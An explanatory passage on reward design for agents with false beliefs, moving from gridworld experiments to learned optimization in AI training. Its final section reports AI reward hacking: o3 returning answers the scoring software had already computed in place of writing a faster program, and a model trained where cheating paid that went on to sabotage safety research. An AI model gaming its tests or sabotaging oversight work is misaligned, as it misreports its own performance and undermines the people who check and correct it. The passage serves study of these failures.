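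The second experiment is closer to the problem of false beliefs. The bird can now plan as far ahead as it likes, but it can see a worm only when it is on the same square. In its model, only what it currently sees matters, so it ignores which corridors it has already checked. This belief is misspecified because no amount of experience can teach the bird to use its memory. The table shows how many worms it would eat in 200,000 steps at the rates that Sorg and colleagues measured.

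| How the bird chooses | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| At random | 1,200 |
| False model, wants only worms | 2 |
| False model, wants worms and novelty | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 23,060 |

A bird that wants exactly what its designer wants does far worse than one that acts at random. This is probably because a new worm never appears where the bird ate the last one, so a bird that keeps going back there can wait forever. The best internal reward gives novelty a weight of 0.989 and worms a weight of 0.147. With that reward, the bird eats almost two thirds as many worms as one that keeps track of where it has looked, although its model still can't predict where the worms are.

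The bird's preference for novelty is a second-best adaptation. If the bird began to keep track of the worms but still wanted mostly novelty, it would probably waste time revisiting corridors it knew to be empty. Sorg and colleagues didn't test this, because they chose the best reward for each bird separately.

### A dislike of being wrong

A compensating utility has to fit one particular false belief. Two further experiments by Sorg and colleagues suggest a more general remedy. In one, the grid contains a dark room covering two squares that the bird can't tell apart. In the other, a fan blows the bird away from the worm whenever the bird stands on a certain square, but the bird plans with a model in which its movements never depend on where the worm is. In both cases the bird would do better to take the longer route.

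A bird that wants only worms doesn't do this. It keeps entering the dark room and coming out on the same side, because it expects to sometimes come out on the other. It also tries to push past the fan. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for going where the bird's recent predictions had been wrong. They also added a temporary reward for actions it had rarely tried, so that it would explore enough to build its model. The table shows the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

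| How the bird chooses | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Wants only worms | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Rewards tuned for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Rewards tuned for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best possible while avoiding the problem squares | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The bird's beliefs about the dark room and the fan are false in different ways, but rewards tuned for one work almost as well for the other. The penalty depends on the bird's record of mistakes, so it doesn't have to fit a particular error. Unlike a compensating utility, the penalty works by keeping the bird away from places where its false belief would mislead it. It would help little if the only route to the worm went through the dark room.

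Sorg and colleagues designed these four environments to expose particular limits, and chose the extra rewards with those limits in mind. The results therefore show that such rewards can help, but not how often they would. A fifth experiment used a standard test designed by others, in which a program learns to swing a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. A reward for the tip's height helped at every level of detail in the program's representation except the coarsest. Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that an agent with no limits would never gain from having goals different from its designer's.

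*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) applies the same approach to evolution, looking for the rewards that would help an animal succeed across a range of environments. On this view, curiosity or a fear of the unfamiliar could have evolved because animals can't plan far enough ahead or represent their surroundings accurately. Such wants would become less useful if the animal overcame these limits. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) develops a method for adjusting an artificial agent's rewards during its lifetime. This could in principle let the agent's wants change as its abilities do, whereas a fixed inherited want could remain after it became less useful.

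### Trained AI systems

Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, applied this reasoning to AI. Training adjusts a system until it scores well, and they argue that this may produce a system with its own objective, which only correlated with a high score during training. Their leading example is evolution and human beings. In another example, a cleaning robot wants to reduce the amount of matter in the world and cleans well only because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. It stops cleaning well once it learns the truth. AI training also has a problem that evolution lacks, because engineers must choose a measure to score, and that measure may itself be a poor proxy for what they want.

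Researchers disagree about how much we can infer about AI training from evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare the unintended goals that training might produce to the human taste for sweeteners without calories. Quintin Pope had argued against this kind of comparison in essays published in 2023. He thinks training is more like what a person learns in one lifetime, because evolution shaped genes, which set up a brain's reward system and ways of learning, while training acts directly on the system that makes the choices. Engineers can also choose the training examples and start again if they dislike the result. These differences make it hard to infer from evolution how often training will go wrong, but the human case still shows that selecting for one objective can produce an intelligent agent that pursues others.

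Experiments on AI systems provide more direct evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated to raise its score. In one task, it was supposed to write a faster program but instead found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched the user's intentions, it said no every time. This suggests that o3 understood what people wanted but cheated anyway, although its answers afterwards may not reflect what guided it at the time. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and in other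 tests it tried to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same rewards thus led to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on what the model had been told about the task.
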